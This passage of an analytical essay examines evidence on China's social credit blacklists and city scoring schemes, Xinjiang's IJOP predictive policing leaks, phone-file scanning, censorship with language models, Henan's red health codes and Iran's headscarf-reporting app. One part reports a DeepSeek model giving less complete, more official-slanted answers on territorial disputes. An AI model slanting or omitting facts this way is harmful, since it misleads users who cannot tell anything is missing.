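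If Zhao pays, the court should remove him from the list within three working days. If it listed him for evasion, such as hiding assets, the entry normally lasts two years, and violence or repeated breaches can add one to three years. He can ask the court to correct a mistaken entry. The court has 15 days to examine his request, and if it refuses, he can take it to the next higher court.

In 2025 courts added 2.34 million entries to the blacklist and 2.67 million were removed through credit repair, according to the Hong Kong financial site etnet's *Supreme Court: 2.3398 Million New Blacklist Entries in 2025* (最高法：2025年新納入失信名單233.98萬人次). A debtor who has ignored several judgments can account for several entries, and neither figure shows how many people are now on the list. New entries fell by 117,000 from 2024, even though courts handled 15% more enforcement cases. Shao Changmao, a deputy head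 of the Supreme Court's enforcement bureau, said the courts had become more precise and no less coercive. Courts held 4,461 people criminally liable in 2025 for refusing to carry out judgments.

China has roughly 1.1 billion adults. Even if every new entry in 2025 had named a different adult, the courts would have listed about one in 470 of them.

The court says pressure from the list has made 18.65 million debtors pay over the years. This is the best official evidence that any part of the social credit system changes behaviour, but the number is better treated as an upper limit. Some of those debtors would have paid anyway, for example because the court had found their bank accounts, and there is no way to tell from the total how many did.

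The list becomes a political tool only when the court judgment behind it is political. This might happen if a journalist lost a defamation suit to a well-connected businessman and refused to publish the court-ordered apology.

### How many cities score their residents

Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, the sociologists who studied Meritown, report that 19 of about 330 cities had behaviour-scoring schemes. Chen and Grossklags gathered material between February and May 2024 and found 56 personal scoring systems, 55 in cities and one for the whole of Hainan province. Local governments had launched these systems between 2017 and 2022.

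Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Chen and Grossklags included small county-level cities. They also included schemes in Hohhot, Anqing and Xianning that barely functioned and had no clear structure or scoring method. China has 297 prefecture-level cities, which rank just below provinces, and 397 county-level ones, so even the higher count is only about 8% of cities. Most of the schemes are in the richer east, and cities in the west usually have none.

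Some city scoring schemes are nonetheless large. Hangzhou's "Qianjiang Score" has more than five million registered users, and Xiamen claims to update its scores in real time. The scores usually draw on identity details (which can include education and marital status), financial and contractual records, compliance with the law, good deeds and dealings with the authorities.

Chen and Grossklags examined four schemes closely. None told residents how much each factor counts towards their score, and only two published detailed indicators. Residents therefore can't work out how a given act would change their score, though Tirole assumes in his model that they can.

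### Meritown's 389 rules

Meritown, a county-level city of a million people in north-east China, is seen as a national model, and its scheme tracks a wider range of behaviour than any other of its kind in the country. The city published its rules in a 2019 regulation. *Trusting by Numbers* (Liu and Rona-Tas, 2024), which Stanford SCCEI summarises, analyses that regulation and 45 other local policy documents. Between 2019 and 2022, Liu and Rona-Tas also spent time in three communities and conducted more than 100 interviews with residents and officials.

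Every adult there starts with 1,000 points, which is level A on an eight-level scale from AAA down to D. Of the 389 rules, 124 add points and 265 deduct them. Banks and agencies such as the traffic police supply the records, and staff of village and neighbourhood committees report everyday conduct, such as how people put out their rubbish. People at AAA get benefits such as cheaper heating, while those at D face police monitoring. Residents can appeal online against a score, but the office that runs the scheme answers to the local party secretary and the mayor.

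Seventy-one of the offences are severe enough to lower a person's level at once. For example, a drunk-driving conviction takes someone from AAA straight to B. The approximate rule counts below are calculated from the percentages that Liu and Rona-Tas report.

| Type of severe offence | Share | Rules (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 25% | 18 |
| Economic | 20% | 14 |
| Unspecified | 20% | 14 |
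| Defying authority | 15% | 11 |
| Disorderly conduct | 10% | 7 |
| Moral or ethical | 10% | 7 |

Petitioning accounts for 67% of the political offences, or about 12 rules. In China, a petition is usually a complaint that a citizen takes to a government office, often bypassing the officials who caused the problem. It is legal, but local officials discourage it because complaints that reach their superiors can damage their careers. Bundling may therefore have turned into capture here, since the rules against petitioning may serve Meritown's officials better than they serve Beijing, which loses a source of information about how those officials behave.

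Liu and Rona-Tas checked the scheme's offences against two legal databases and found that 66% of those that led to point deductions, and 83% of the severe ones, already carried a legal or regulatory sanction. Defenders of the system can fairly say that much of it only adds a second penalty for conduct that is already illegal. But with the remaining third, about 90 of the 265 penalties, the city government punished conduct that no law punished.

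The city could also change the rules faster than a legislature could change a law. During the pandemic it quickly added a 10-point penalty for not wearing a mask and a 100-point reward for helping with disease control. When it ran a campaign for civic engagement, it added more rewards for volunteering. Clerks made these changes, which correspond to the revision step in Irena's city.

A points table also makes very different acts equivalent. In Meritown, a person who abuses a family member loses 50 points and can earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. The table does not account for intent or circumstances, which a judge would consider.

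The rules do not fall equally on everyone. Rural residents face 28% of the penalties, compared with 12% for urban residents, and have access to only 6% of the reward opportunities, compared with 48%. (These are presumably shares of the rules for particular groups, since 81% of the reward indicators and 67% of the penalty indicators apply to the whole population.)

Officials have more ways than other people to earn points and climb to AAA, but also more ways to lose them, such as playing cards at work or being rude to a member of the public. To stay eligible for promotion, they must earn bonus points every year, and since 2020 only volunteering has counted towards these. Liu and Rona-Tas interpret this as an attempt to discipline the state as well as society. The scheme also penalises people in other occupations. A schoolteacher loses 20 points for private tutoring on the side, and a company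 head can lose 50 if the firm goes bankrupt.

Meritown is strong evidence that a Chinese city combined political and ordinary conduct in one scheme, but much weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because the researchers chose the most wide-ranging scheme and its rules predate the limits of December 2020. The number of rules also doesn't show how often officials applied them. Thousands of people, or almost nobody, might have lost their level under the twelve rules on petitioning, and the number of people the police were watching can't be known without the number of residents at D. It is also unclear whether neighbours and employers paid any attention to the grade.

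### Who scores well in Longshan

*Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, gives more information about how people use a scheme in "Longshan", in northern China. It combines 2,362,201 records of residents' participation between 2019 and 2023 with 135 interviews and ten months of observation between 2023 and 2025.

Longshan residents can take part through their own community, which earns few points, or through city-level activities, which earn many. The two differ mainly in volunteer hours. The researchers sorted participants into five groups. A small, well-resourced group took part often, by several routes, and earned the highest scores. Most people took part occasionally, only through their community, and scored low.

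The *dama*, a colloquial word for middle-aged and older women, who have free time and know the staff who run the scheme, score highest. Working Communist Party members are generally better connected but come second because they are busy. Freelance or retired street cleaners and maintenance workers have plenty of time and have repeatedly taken part, yet their scores are close to zero. The paper puts this down mainly to their weak ties with the staff, who apply the criteria flexibly.

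Chen and Grossklags suggest that the system's rigid technology makes it harder to game, but they worked from public documents and acknowledge that unpublished rules and practices may differ. The fieldwork is better evidence on this point. In Longshan, software may add up the hours correctly, but a person still decides whose hours count and who gets into the well-rewarded activities.

This should worry a ruler who hopes to use the score as Tirole describes. If a high score mostly means that someone has spare time and a friend on the neighbourhood committee, strangers who know how the scheme works have little reason to respect the score.

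The fieldwork in Longshan and Meritown doesn't show whether scoring changed what people did. The *dama* may have volunteered as much before there were points for it. To find out, researchers would need to compare behaviour under the scheme with records from before it began, or with a similar city that had no scheme. Interviews help explain why someone signed up for a clean-up, but people's accounts of their own motives are a poor substitute for such a comparison, especially when the government runs the scheme.

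### If there is no national score

The Chinese government does not give each citizen a single score, and researchers who have studied the system have repeatedly reported that no national scoring regime exists. Most cities do not score their residents, and those that do use different scales and rating bands. The blacklists apply nationwide, but they record particular offences and do not rank the law-abiding.

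Political scoring does exist in some places, although some people take this correction too far and dismiss it as a myth. A Meritown resident who dropped a level for a lawful petition was still penalised, even though the next province had no similar scheme. Liu and Rona-Tas reject the picture of a uniform instrument of authoritarian control, but they also conclude that the scheme reflects the priorities of local officials, who wrote many of its indicators vaguely enough to use at their discretion. Such vagueness can make a local rule worse for the person being scored than a clear national one.

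Fragmentation limits what the centre can do, at least for now. A grade from one city means little in another, so people may be able to escape a bad one by moving, and Beijing could not tighten control everywhere with a single change to the scoring. But Beijing named model cities so that other places could copy what worked. The limits of 2020 and 2026 suggest that central officials did not want Meritown's penalties copied, but these limits are policy choices, and no technical barrier prevents a different choice.

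### A Chinese warning about prediction

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Sichuan Normal University*, Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate at Sichuan University's law school, warned about a different kind of change. News outlets abroad picked up the story from the *South China Morning Post*. According to UA.News' *Chinese legal scholar*, Lin uses "social rating" to mean turning people's online and offline activity into numbers, with big data and predictive algorithms, so that officials can anticipate what they will do. Such a rating would work as a risk flag, unlike Meritown's score.

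He argues that a rating can harm people without formally affecting their rights, because a low rating that looks like mere information may still affect how a hospital, lender or welfare office treats them. According to the Indian news agency IANS, he also warns that poor data or a flawed model would produce unfair results. He fears that without strict data rules and real oversight, a tool for managing risk could become one for watching behaviour.

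Lin warns of a danger but offers no evidence that China intends to introduce a national AI score, as the Russian technology site iXBT points out in *Scientists Warn That AI Could Turn China's Social Rating into a Surveillance System* (2026). He also describes the existing system as fragmented. His work had state funding, and he thinks the technology could help governments notice what citizens need and spend money better. His example is a platform in Anhui province that combines data from different agencies to find people on low incomes, so that the authorities can offer them help.

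## Leaked files and software analysis from China's police and censors

Police in Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, were flagging people by prediction nine years before Lin Jianxing warned about it. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) gathers records about residents, flags as a risk anyone whose behaviour looks abnormal, and sends officials to investigate. It is separate from the social credit system, and its consequences are far worse. Xinjiang's nearly 11 million Uyghurs are mostly Muslim, as are several smaller peoples there. From 2017 the authorities held up to a million, possibly more, people from these groups in what officials called political education camps, and the IJOP supplied many of the names.

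Outsiders know the platform mainly from one copy of a police app and a few leaked files, nearly all from 2015 to 2019.

### From a meter reading to a camp

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that the IJOP draws on security cameras, some with facial recognition, and on "wifi sniffers", devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also receives records from checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters and petrol stations, where drivers must swipe an identity card before filling up. Officials gather the rest in person. Since 2014 the Xinjiang authorities have sent 200,000 of them, from government offices and state companies, to visit people regularly at home. The app prompts them to enter details as small as a resident's blood type.

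The platform then looks for irregularities. It flags people whose phones have gone silent, who have stayed abroad too long, or who buy petrol for a car registered to someone else. It also flags people because of what their relatives do, for instance opening a new phone account. Most of these rules don't mention religion or ethnicity, but the app treats unauthorised preaching and donations to mosques as suspicious.

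If the system flags a household's electricity use as unusually high, an official receives an alert on his phone with the dates and the meter reading. He investigates and picks a reason from a menu, which includes new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable household use, and "no explanation". He must also state whether the police should investigate further, and why. His answers go back into the platform.

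If someone is marked as suspicious, officials consider the person's general conduct along with other information and decide whether to detain them. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of detainees and finds no sign that courts or prosecutors took part, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve every arrest.

Other people aren't detained, but they can't move around freely. After several weeks in a police detention centre, Alim (a pseudonym used by Human Rights Watch) was released and went wherever he liked for a week. Then an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and the police told him to keep out of public places. When he objected that he had been fine all week, an officer said they updated the list every day.

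The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) reconstructs one case from a leaked police database. The IJOP sent police in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, an order to investigate a group on the messaging app WeChat, where someone had offered free travel to a relative of a supposed extremist. The one man they rounded up had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. The police apparently picked him because his sister had once invited another couple to an online religious discussion. They wrote that he "has good behavior and we do not have any suspicion". Although he was a false positive by their own account, they confiscated his phone, arranged for an official to watch his household, and entered a record about him in the system. That record would presumably make him easier to flag again.

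### Inside the app

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officials' app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineer it. They recreated dozens of the app's screens from the code of a version published in November 2017, and read the source code for pages that would not load. Someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots.

The researchers had no username or password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could see the app's questions but none of the answers. They also could not examine the central system that chooses whom to flag. Some code in an app may not be in use. This app contained a face-recognition login from Face++, a large Chinese company, but that code did not work, and the company denied having any relationship with the IJOP.

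Much of the app is a very long form in which officials can assign a person to one of 36 problem types and record whether that person uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, such as WhatsApp or a virtual private network. No Chinese law makes it a crime for individuals to use these tools. The app also scores officials on how they carry out their tasks and logs their location when they file a report. Like Meritown's scheme, it is partly a way for superiors to control their staff.

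### One week in June 2017

In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, secret documents that reached it through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. They include four bulletins about the IJOP from the second half of June 2017. ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* names two of the experts who authenticated the papers, James Mulvenon of the American firm Defense Group and the Xinjiang researcher Adrian Zenz. Two other people recognised the signature of Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official. Former detainees corroborated the contents, according to ICIJ's *About the China Cables Investigation*.

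ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), the most revealing of the four, covers the week of 19 to 25 June in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The platform flagged 24,412 people there that week.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
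| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |

These outcomes add up to 23,993, but the bulletin's figures for the four prefectures add up to 24,612, so someone miscounted, miscopied or mistranslated. The errors are too small to change the overall pattern.

The 64% does not prove that the flags were accurate, because officials could send people to the camps without showing that an offence had occurred. ICIJ's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) orders officials to check people one by one, report within three days, and put anyone they cannot clear into "concentrated training". Under that rule, a suspect goes to a camp unless somebody removes the suspicion, so a flag can lead to the same detention that is later taken as evidence of its accuracy.

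Prefectures using the same platform made very different decisions about the people it flagged. Hotan sent 75% of the people flagged there to the camps and criminally detained another 17%. Kezhou sent 28% to the camps. Kashgar had two-thirds of all the flags but reported no criminal detentions. The people flagged may have differed between prefectures, but gaps this large are hard to explain unless local officials had a good deal of discretion.

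Bulletin 14 also tells prefectures to base a person's punishment on the "weights" of their tags, and to treat people with several tags more harshly. This is close to a social score, except that only the authorities see it. Tirole's mechanism can't work with a secret score, since neighbours and landlords don't know it exists. If the IJOP makes people obey, it is mainly because they fear what officials will do.

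In the bulletin, Zhu's office complained about the results, including flags on people who had moved away, phones registered under false names, and dead people whose documents someone else was using. It called students and public officials difficult to handle and criticised perfunctory checks.

### The people on the Aksu list

The bulletin gives the number of people the platform flagged but not the reasons. Human Rights Watch's 2020 analysis covers a spreadsheet that does give reasons, titled "List of IJOP Trainees". It names more than 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture whom officials sent to camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. An anonymous source in Xinjiang gave the list to Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the American government, and the broadcaster passed it on to Human Rights Watch.

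To test the list, Human Rights Watch showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who identified 18 of the names as close relatives. The organisation also looked up nearly 200 national identity numbers on the court blacklist of people who ignore judgments and found two, about the same rate as for another leaked list, from Karakax. Fourteen of the 27 Chinese phone numbers led to WeChat accounts, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. Recordings from the same source carried coordinates from inside a building complex that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had identified as a camp. A search of published court verdicts for 20 people whose crimes appear on the list found no matches, but that database is far from complete.

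The best confirmation came when Human Rights Watch rang a foreign number on the list and a detainee's sister answered. The list gives the reason for detaining the woman, "Ms T", as "links to sensitive countries" and records that she received four calls from that number in March 2017, with their length in seconds.

Others were on the list because they had switched off their phones repeatedly, travelled to another city, or failed to pay rent on a piece of land. Officials detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and for letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. In some entries, being young is a reason for distrust. About 10% of those listed were there for "terrorism" or "extremism", but the authorities did not accuse any of them of committing or plotting violence. Roughly four in five of that group were merely related to someone else under suspicion.

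An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the authorities at first arrested people who spread terrorist videos or took part in riots. The official said that every locality then received a quota for arrests, and the authorities began picking up people who drank, quarrelled with neighbours or seemed lazy, and accusing them of extremism.

The same official said the checks became less thorough over time. When the platform lost track of a villager, officials would visit and ask whether he had been working in the fields and hadn't gone anywhere. If he said yes, they filled in the form and left. The official said they had too many tasks to do properly and everyone wanted to quit.

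If this account is typical, the detention figures reaching Zhu's office included drunks whom the police had relabelled as extremists, and the village reports listed people as being at work when nobody had really checked. This metric drift happened within about two years. The account comes from only one official, but the Urumqi files support part of it, since they show the authorities trying to weed out "filler" tips that police and residents had submitted to raise their numbers.

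By 2018 and 2019 officials were also using IJOP data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose model Party members. In Turpan, they used it to select "politically reliable" people for factory work elsewhere in China, often under coercive conditions. A mark first made as a reason to investigate someone could therefore also affect their access to jobs and anti-poverty programmes.

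### Eleven million phone searches

Police in Urumqi made residents install an app called Jingwang Weishi, which searched their phones for any of about 50,000 files that the police considered violent or terrorist. For each of these files, the app had a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. It compared these hashes with those of the files on the phone and reported any match.

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2023) analyses this list and a table of search results, both from the database The Intercept obtained. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones, in a city of 3.5 million people. It found about 1,000 different files from the list on 1,400 phones, or about one in 860 of those searched.

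The evidence that these files are authentic is stronger than for the Aksu list because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or judgement. The Open Technology Fund and the *New York Times* had each reverse-engineered a different Xinjiang police app and found hashes in it. All but 29 of the roughly 50,000 hashes in the leaked list also appear in the newspaper's longer list. The search results match the output format that the Open Technology Fund found in Jingwang Weishi.

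Human Rights Watch emphasises that 57% of the matched files were common religious material, such as readings of the Quran. But only 12% of the flagged phones held such material, while nearly 42% held something violent or gruesome. One person with a recording of every chapter of the Quran could account for more than a hundred files, which probably explains much of the difference. Both phone percentages are uncertain because 48% of the phones contained files that Human Rights Watch could not identify.

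A gruesome video is poor evidence of terrorism. The police list included footage apparently made by Mexican drug cartels, a documentary about the Tiananmen massacre, and two episodes of a Chinese travel show that mentioned the war in Syria.

The low number of matches doesn't prove that the searches had no effect, because people may have deleted files or changed their habits. Some residents went back to older phones. In Qidaowan, a neighbourhood of about 30,000 people, police searched 2,057 phones and scanned 935 faces in one week of 2018 and found no suspects. Police reports from elsewhere in the city record complaints from residents who had to hand over their phones three times in one night.

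The leaked files show that visits to one Urumqi mosque over a four-month period fell by 80,000 from the year before, a drop of more than 96%. But the mosque had lost its imam and closed for a while, and police attributed the drop to worshippers leaving the city, going to camps or becoming afraid. Fear therefore explains only part of the drop.

Each leak records people at a different stage of the process. Bulletin 14 counts everyone flagged in a week, but gives no names or reasons. The Aksu list gives reasons, but only for people whom officials detained, so it can't show how many others received foreign calls and were left alone. The phone records cover everyone searched, but end before the police response. Because the leaks come from different places, nobody can combine them to follow one group of people from the first record to release. They show in detail what police did in Urumqi and southern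 Xinjiang around the height of the campaign, but are much weaker evidence about Shanghai, or about Xinjiang in 2026.

### How much of this was machine learning

The software that outsiders have seen is simpler than the Chinese authorities advertised. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the IJOP seemed to run on "if a, then b" rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019) shows the result of another such rule, a list of 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account with the same identity card at least three times since September 2015. A database query can produce that list without a model trained on past cases. The phone searches were also simple, because an app that compares hashes recognises only exact copies.

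Face recognition does depend on trained classifiers. One screenshot from a police phone in Urumqi shows five possible matches for a face, the best of them rated 95.58% likely to be correct. It also shows an instruction to arrest the person immediately if the identification is right.

Darren Byler, an anthropologist who reviewed the database for The Intercept, thinks machine learning was becoming more important by 2018 and 2019. He points to the face scans and to a growing number of orders from the IJOP, 40 of which reached a single precinct in 2018. The face scans are good evidence for his view, but the growing number of orders isn't, because a fixed rule can generate any number of them. Human Rights Watch could not determine whether the central system used more advanced methods.

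The safest reading is that classifiers helped to identify people, mostly fixed rules marked them as suspicious, and humans decided what to do about it. On that reading, the system still relied mainly on rules like the clerk's table in Irena's city, though with much better records. Those rules made the flags easier to explain but no fairer, as in the case of Ms T, whose file records a clear reason for an unfair detention.

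A fixed rule can also affect a very large number of people. Officials treated Zapya, a phone-to-phone file-sharing app, as a sign of possible extremism because some people used it to share religious recordings. ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs 'One by One' for Using a Mobile App* reports that one of the bulletins put the number of Uyghur users at more than 1.8 million and described nearly 4,000 of them as "unauthorized imams". Flagging every user would have put about one Uyghur in six under suspicion.

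### Informants and police organisation

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that foreigners pay too much attention to the technology. In *The Sentinel State*, he attributes China's political control less to face recognition and location tracking than to the manpower of a Leninist surveillance state, in which the ruling party organises people to watch one another (Cheung 2024).

In Asia Experts Forum's *Professor Minxin Pei on his book "The Sentinel State"*, Pei explains that China's authorities first recruited police and spies, then developed better ways to identify their main targets, and only afterwards adopted modern equipment. One of the older methods is the labour-intensive "Key Population" programme, under which police keep a list of people and must check on them regularly.

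China has relatively few specialised political police. Pei estimates in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the domestic security branch has about 100,000 agents, alongside some 2 million uniformed police. East Germany's Stasi employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6% of the population, and the same ratio in China would mean 8.4 million. Pei sees this as evidence of how much the state gains by focusing on priority people and places and by spreading the work beyond its secret police.

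The small force and its methods are older than the cameras and databases, which favours Pei's interpretation of the numbers. The same numbers could also be used to argue that this equipment now does the work for which the Stasi needed officers. Pei does think that combining the technology with the older methods makes surveillance more effective.

Evidence from Xinjiang supports him in one respect. Qidaowan had 40 street-corner police stations, or one for every 750 residents. The Xinjiang Documentation Project has more than 400,000 reports that police in Urumqi received between April 2017 and April 2019 through an app for tips from state workers and civilians. But no informant could have found the 4,122 people with three short-lived accounts, who were scattered across the region. Software greatly increased the number of people whom officials could suspect, and officials then had to visit them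 all. A shortage of people who would carry out those visits honestly weakened the system more than any limit on its data did.

Poor engineering may have weakened the surveillance too. Another Xinjiang tracking database came to light because someone had left it exposed online. The digital rights group EFF wrote that the leak proved the surveillance was more than "security theater", but also raised doubts about the competence of the people running it.

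### What the Chinese government says

China's embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news" in a statement to the *Guardian*, one of ICIJ's partners. It said there were no detention camps in Xinjiang, only vocational education and training centres set up to prevent terrorism. The government had earlier denied the camps existed at all. Human Rights Watch sent questions to Landasoft, the company behind the Urumqi police database, and to CETC, the state-owned military contractor that built the IJOP, but neither answered.

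The security threat was real. In 2014, attackers stabbed people at a train station and bombed a market. The government claimed in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, and it says systems like the IJOP let police target criminals "with precision".

The general denial is very hard to believe because app code, recognised names and a working phone number all support the leaked files. The claim of precision is almost as hard to believe. If the police were mainly finding terrorists, we would expect at least some of the more than 200 people on the Aksu list held for terrorism or extremism to be accused of violence, but none are. Mass detention may also have stopped some real attacks, but there is no way to estimate how many from these files.

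### Leaks and language models in 2025 and 2026

Procurement records provide some evidence from outside Xinjiang, though they show what an authority meant to buy, not how it used it. Human Rights Watch found a record from January 2020 describing an IJOP that CETC built for 281 million yuan in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, where many Hui Muslims live. How the police there use it is unclear. Research grants are even weaker evidence, because they show only ambition. In 2017 a new CETC laboratory in Urumqi funded projects that suggest an interest in predicting people's everyday lives from their phones and movements.

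A newer leak comes from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship and surveillance equipment to other governments. The research group InterSecLab analysed the files, and Nathan Law (2026) summarises its findings in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*. AI components scan internet traffic for patterns and anomalies, score behaviour, and mark some users or connections as suspicious. Human analysts then review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do. An analyst who raises the sensitivity can put many more people under suspicion without changing any rule about what is forbidden. The files are good evidence of what Geedge can supply, but customers may not use everything they buy.

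Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, wants to show dissidents that the censors have weaknesses. He argues that people who censor themselves or use coded language leave AI with too little dissent to learn from, and that human reviewers therefore still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

Ordinary users sometimes see automated censorship happen. In September 2025, microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about immortality, which appeared on his computer but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tried the same phrase with the same result. This shows that software blocks private messages within moments, but a simple keyword filter could do that as well as a language model could.

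The best evidence for the use of language models in censorship is a leaked 300-gigabyte dataset. According to the citizen media site Global Voices, it contains 133,000 pieces of content, with prompts that instruct a model how to classify and rank sensitive material in 38 categories, from culture and sports to politics. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a model trained this way would be much more efficient and discerning than keyword filters and manual review. But nobody has established where the data came from. The dataset shows that someone prepared a model to sort public opinion for political sensitivity, but not whether any censor relied on the result.

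Censorship of a chatbot's answers is much easier to confirm, because anyone can ask the chatbot a question. Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked two versions of DeepSeek's R1 model, released about four months apart in 2025, to list China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea. The earlier version answered in detail with a slight official slant, while the later one revealed less and defended China's position more firmly. Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "Socialist Core Values" since 2023, and a government-backed institute has built a test of 400,000 prompts that covers political correctness, among other things. The search engine Baidu and the social media platform Weibo have added DeepSeek to their services, so a user who looks up a sensitive topic may get the official account without noticing that anything is missing.

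Evidence that language models are used for surveillance is thinner. OpenAI has reported that some Chinese users employed its models to monitor social media comments critical of China and to write posts attacking dissidents. Global Voices' description of the report does not establish that these users worked for the police. None of these leaks shows a Chinese police force using a language model to decide whom to detain.

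It is also unclear whether AI has made control cheaper. An institute backed by Taiwan's government estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. Later figures might show whether software is replacing censors and home visits, but Law cites none, and the 2019 estimate is too early to reflect the effect of language models.

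## Case reports from political crises in China, Iran and Russia

The Xinjiang files mostly describe a region that the police already dominated. A political crisis is a harder test of surveillance, because the people being watched are angry and sometimes in large numbers. Well-documented cases include a 2022 banking scandal in China, Iran's headscarf enforcement and its uprising of January 2026, and a one-man protest in the Moscow metro in 2019.

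### Red codes for bank depositors

In 2020 China introduced a health code, shown on people's phones, to contain Covid-19. The code was based on a person's travel and health records and could be green, yellow or red, according to Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*. Green allowed normal movement, yellow was an intermediate warning, and red meant 14 days in quarantine. The code worked like a crime-risk flag, but for infection. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, report that some people's codes turned red without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

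In April 2022 four small banks in Henan province stopped cash withdrawals after a shareholder fled. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and many saw their health codes turn red. According to the political scientist Patricia Thornton, passengers' codes changed when they scanned the sign at the south exit of the city's railway station, and they then could not leave.

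Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin made the decision, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Feng was a senior official in the city's political and legal affairs commission, the Communist Party body that oversees the police and courts, and also ran a department of the epidemic command centre. Zhang, his deputy in that department, headed the city's Communist Youth League. They had two officials and a deputy manager at a city data company carry out the decision.

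The five officials gave red codes to 1,317 depositors. According to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*, 446 of these depositors had their codes turn red when they scanned a code at a particular site. If Sixth Tone is right that only 446 were in Zhengzhou, the other 871, about two-thirds, were outside the city. Some lived as far away as Liaoning, in the north-east.

On 22 June the city's discipline inspectors announced that they had punished all five. Feng lost his party title and his post, and Zhang was demoted, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Lawyers told the magazine that nobody had settled who was liable for the invasion of privacy.

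This is the clearest documented case of capture in China, even though the officials' superiors also wanted stability. Much of the harm fell on the national government, because turning bank customers' health codes red makes the codes a less reliable guide to infection and gives everyone else a reason to distrust them.

Some doubt remains about whether more senior officials were involved in the decision. The inspectors who said that Feng and Zhang had acted "without authorization" worked for the same city. In July, after the punishments, depositors' codes began turning red again. Someone still in office may have ordered this, or the city may have failed to remove the names from a database. Either explanation fits Yu and Creemers' view that the punished officials were scapegoats.

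Despite the red codes, several thousand depositors gathered outside the Zhengzhou branch of the central bank. Police and men in white shirts beat many of them and put dozens in hospital. Thornton reports that many others had planned to come but could not use public transport because their codes were red.

### How zero-Covid ended

By October 2022 China had spent more than two years under "zero-Covid", a policy of lockdowns and movement controls meant to stop every outbreak. That month, banners against the surveillance state and a "dictator" appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. In November people protested in several cities, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for censors to find. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. The authorities also detained or put pressure on some protesters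 and suppressed public discussion of the protests.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", in which a government flags too many people, provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosens its controls. Events in China fit this sequence, but the term probably overstates the role of flagging. Zero-Covid also confined people who had done nothing to turn their codes red, and Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention mounting economic and administrative strain. Officials said the latest variant had weakened. Beijing might have given up the policy that winter even without protests. There is also no direct evidence that the Henan scandal brought people onto the streets in November.

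The account is more convincing about the limits of the surveillance, which was good at identifying individuals but less effective against people protesting about the same thing in many places. Red codes could keep a few hundred depositors off the trains, but giving them to everyone who was tired of lockdowns would have amounted to another lockdown.

### Number plates and headscarves in Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. Mass protests under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" began in September 2022, and the authorities have since supplemented the morality police with electronic surveillance. The fullest account is the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). Iran refused to let the mission into the country, so the report relies on interviews with 287 people, as well as documents, expert analysis and other evidence.

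In April 2024 Iranian police began the "Noor plan", which sent officers nationwide to confront women without headscarves. The authorities also flew drones over public places in Tehran and southern Iran, and reportedly installed face recognition at the gate of Tehran's Amirkabir University. Investigators believe the authorities also use cameras on major roads to detect uncovered women, according to AccessWDUN (2025).

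The mission obtained a copy of Nazer, a police app. The police and people the state has vetted can use it to report a woman seen in a car without a headscarf, by entering the number plate, place, date and time. The app flags the car and alerts the police, and the registered owner immediately gets a warning by text message. If the owner ignores it, the police can impound the car.

The app needs very little artificial intelligence, because a person decides that a woman's hair is showing and a database matches the number plate to a phone number. In September 2024 the police extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport. If the warning goes to a taxi's owner, he presumably has a reason to make passengers cover up, just as Irena's friend had a reason to stop calling her.

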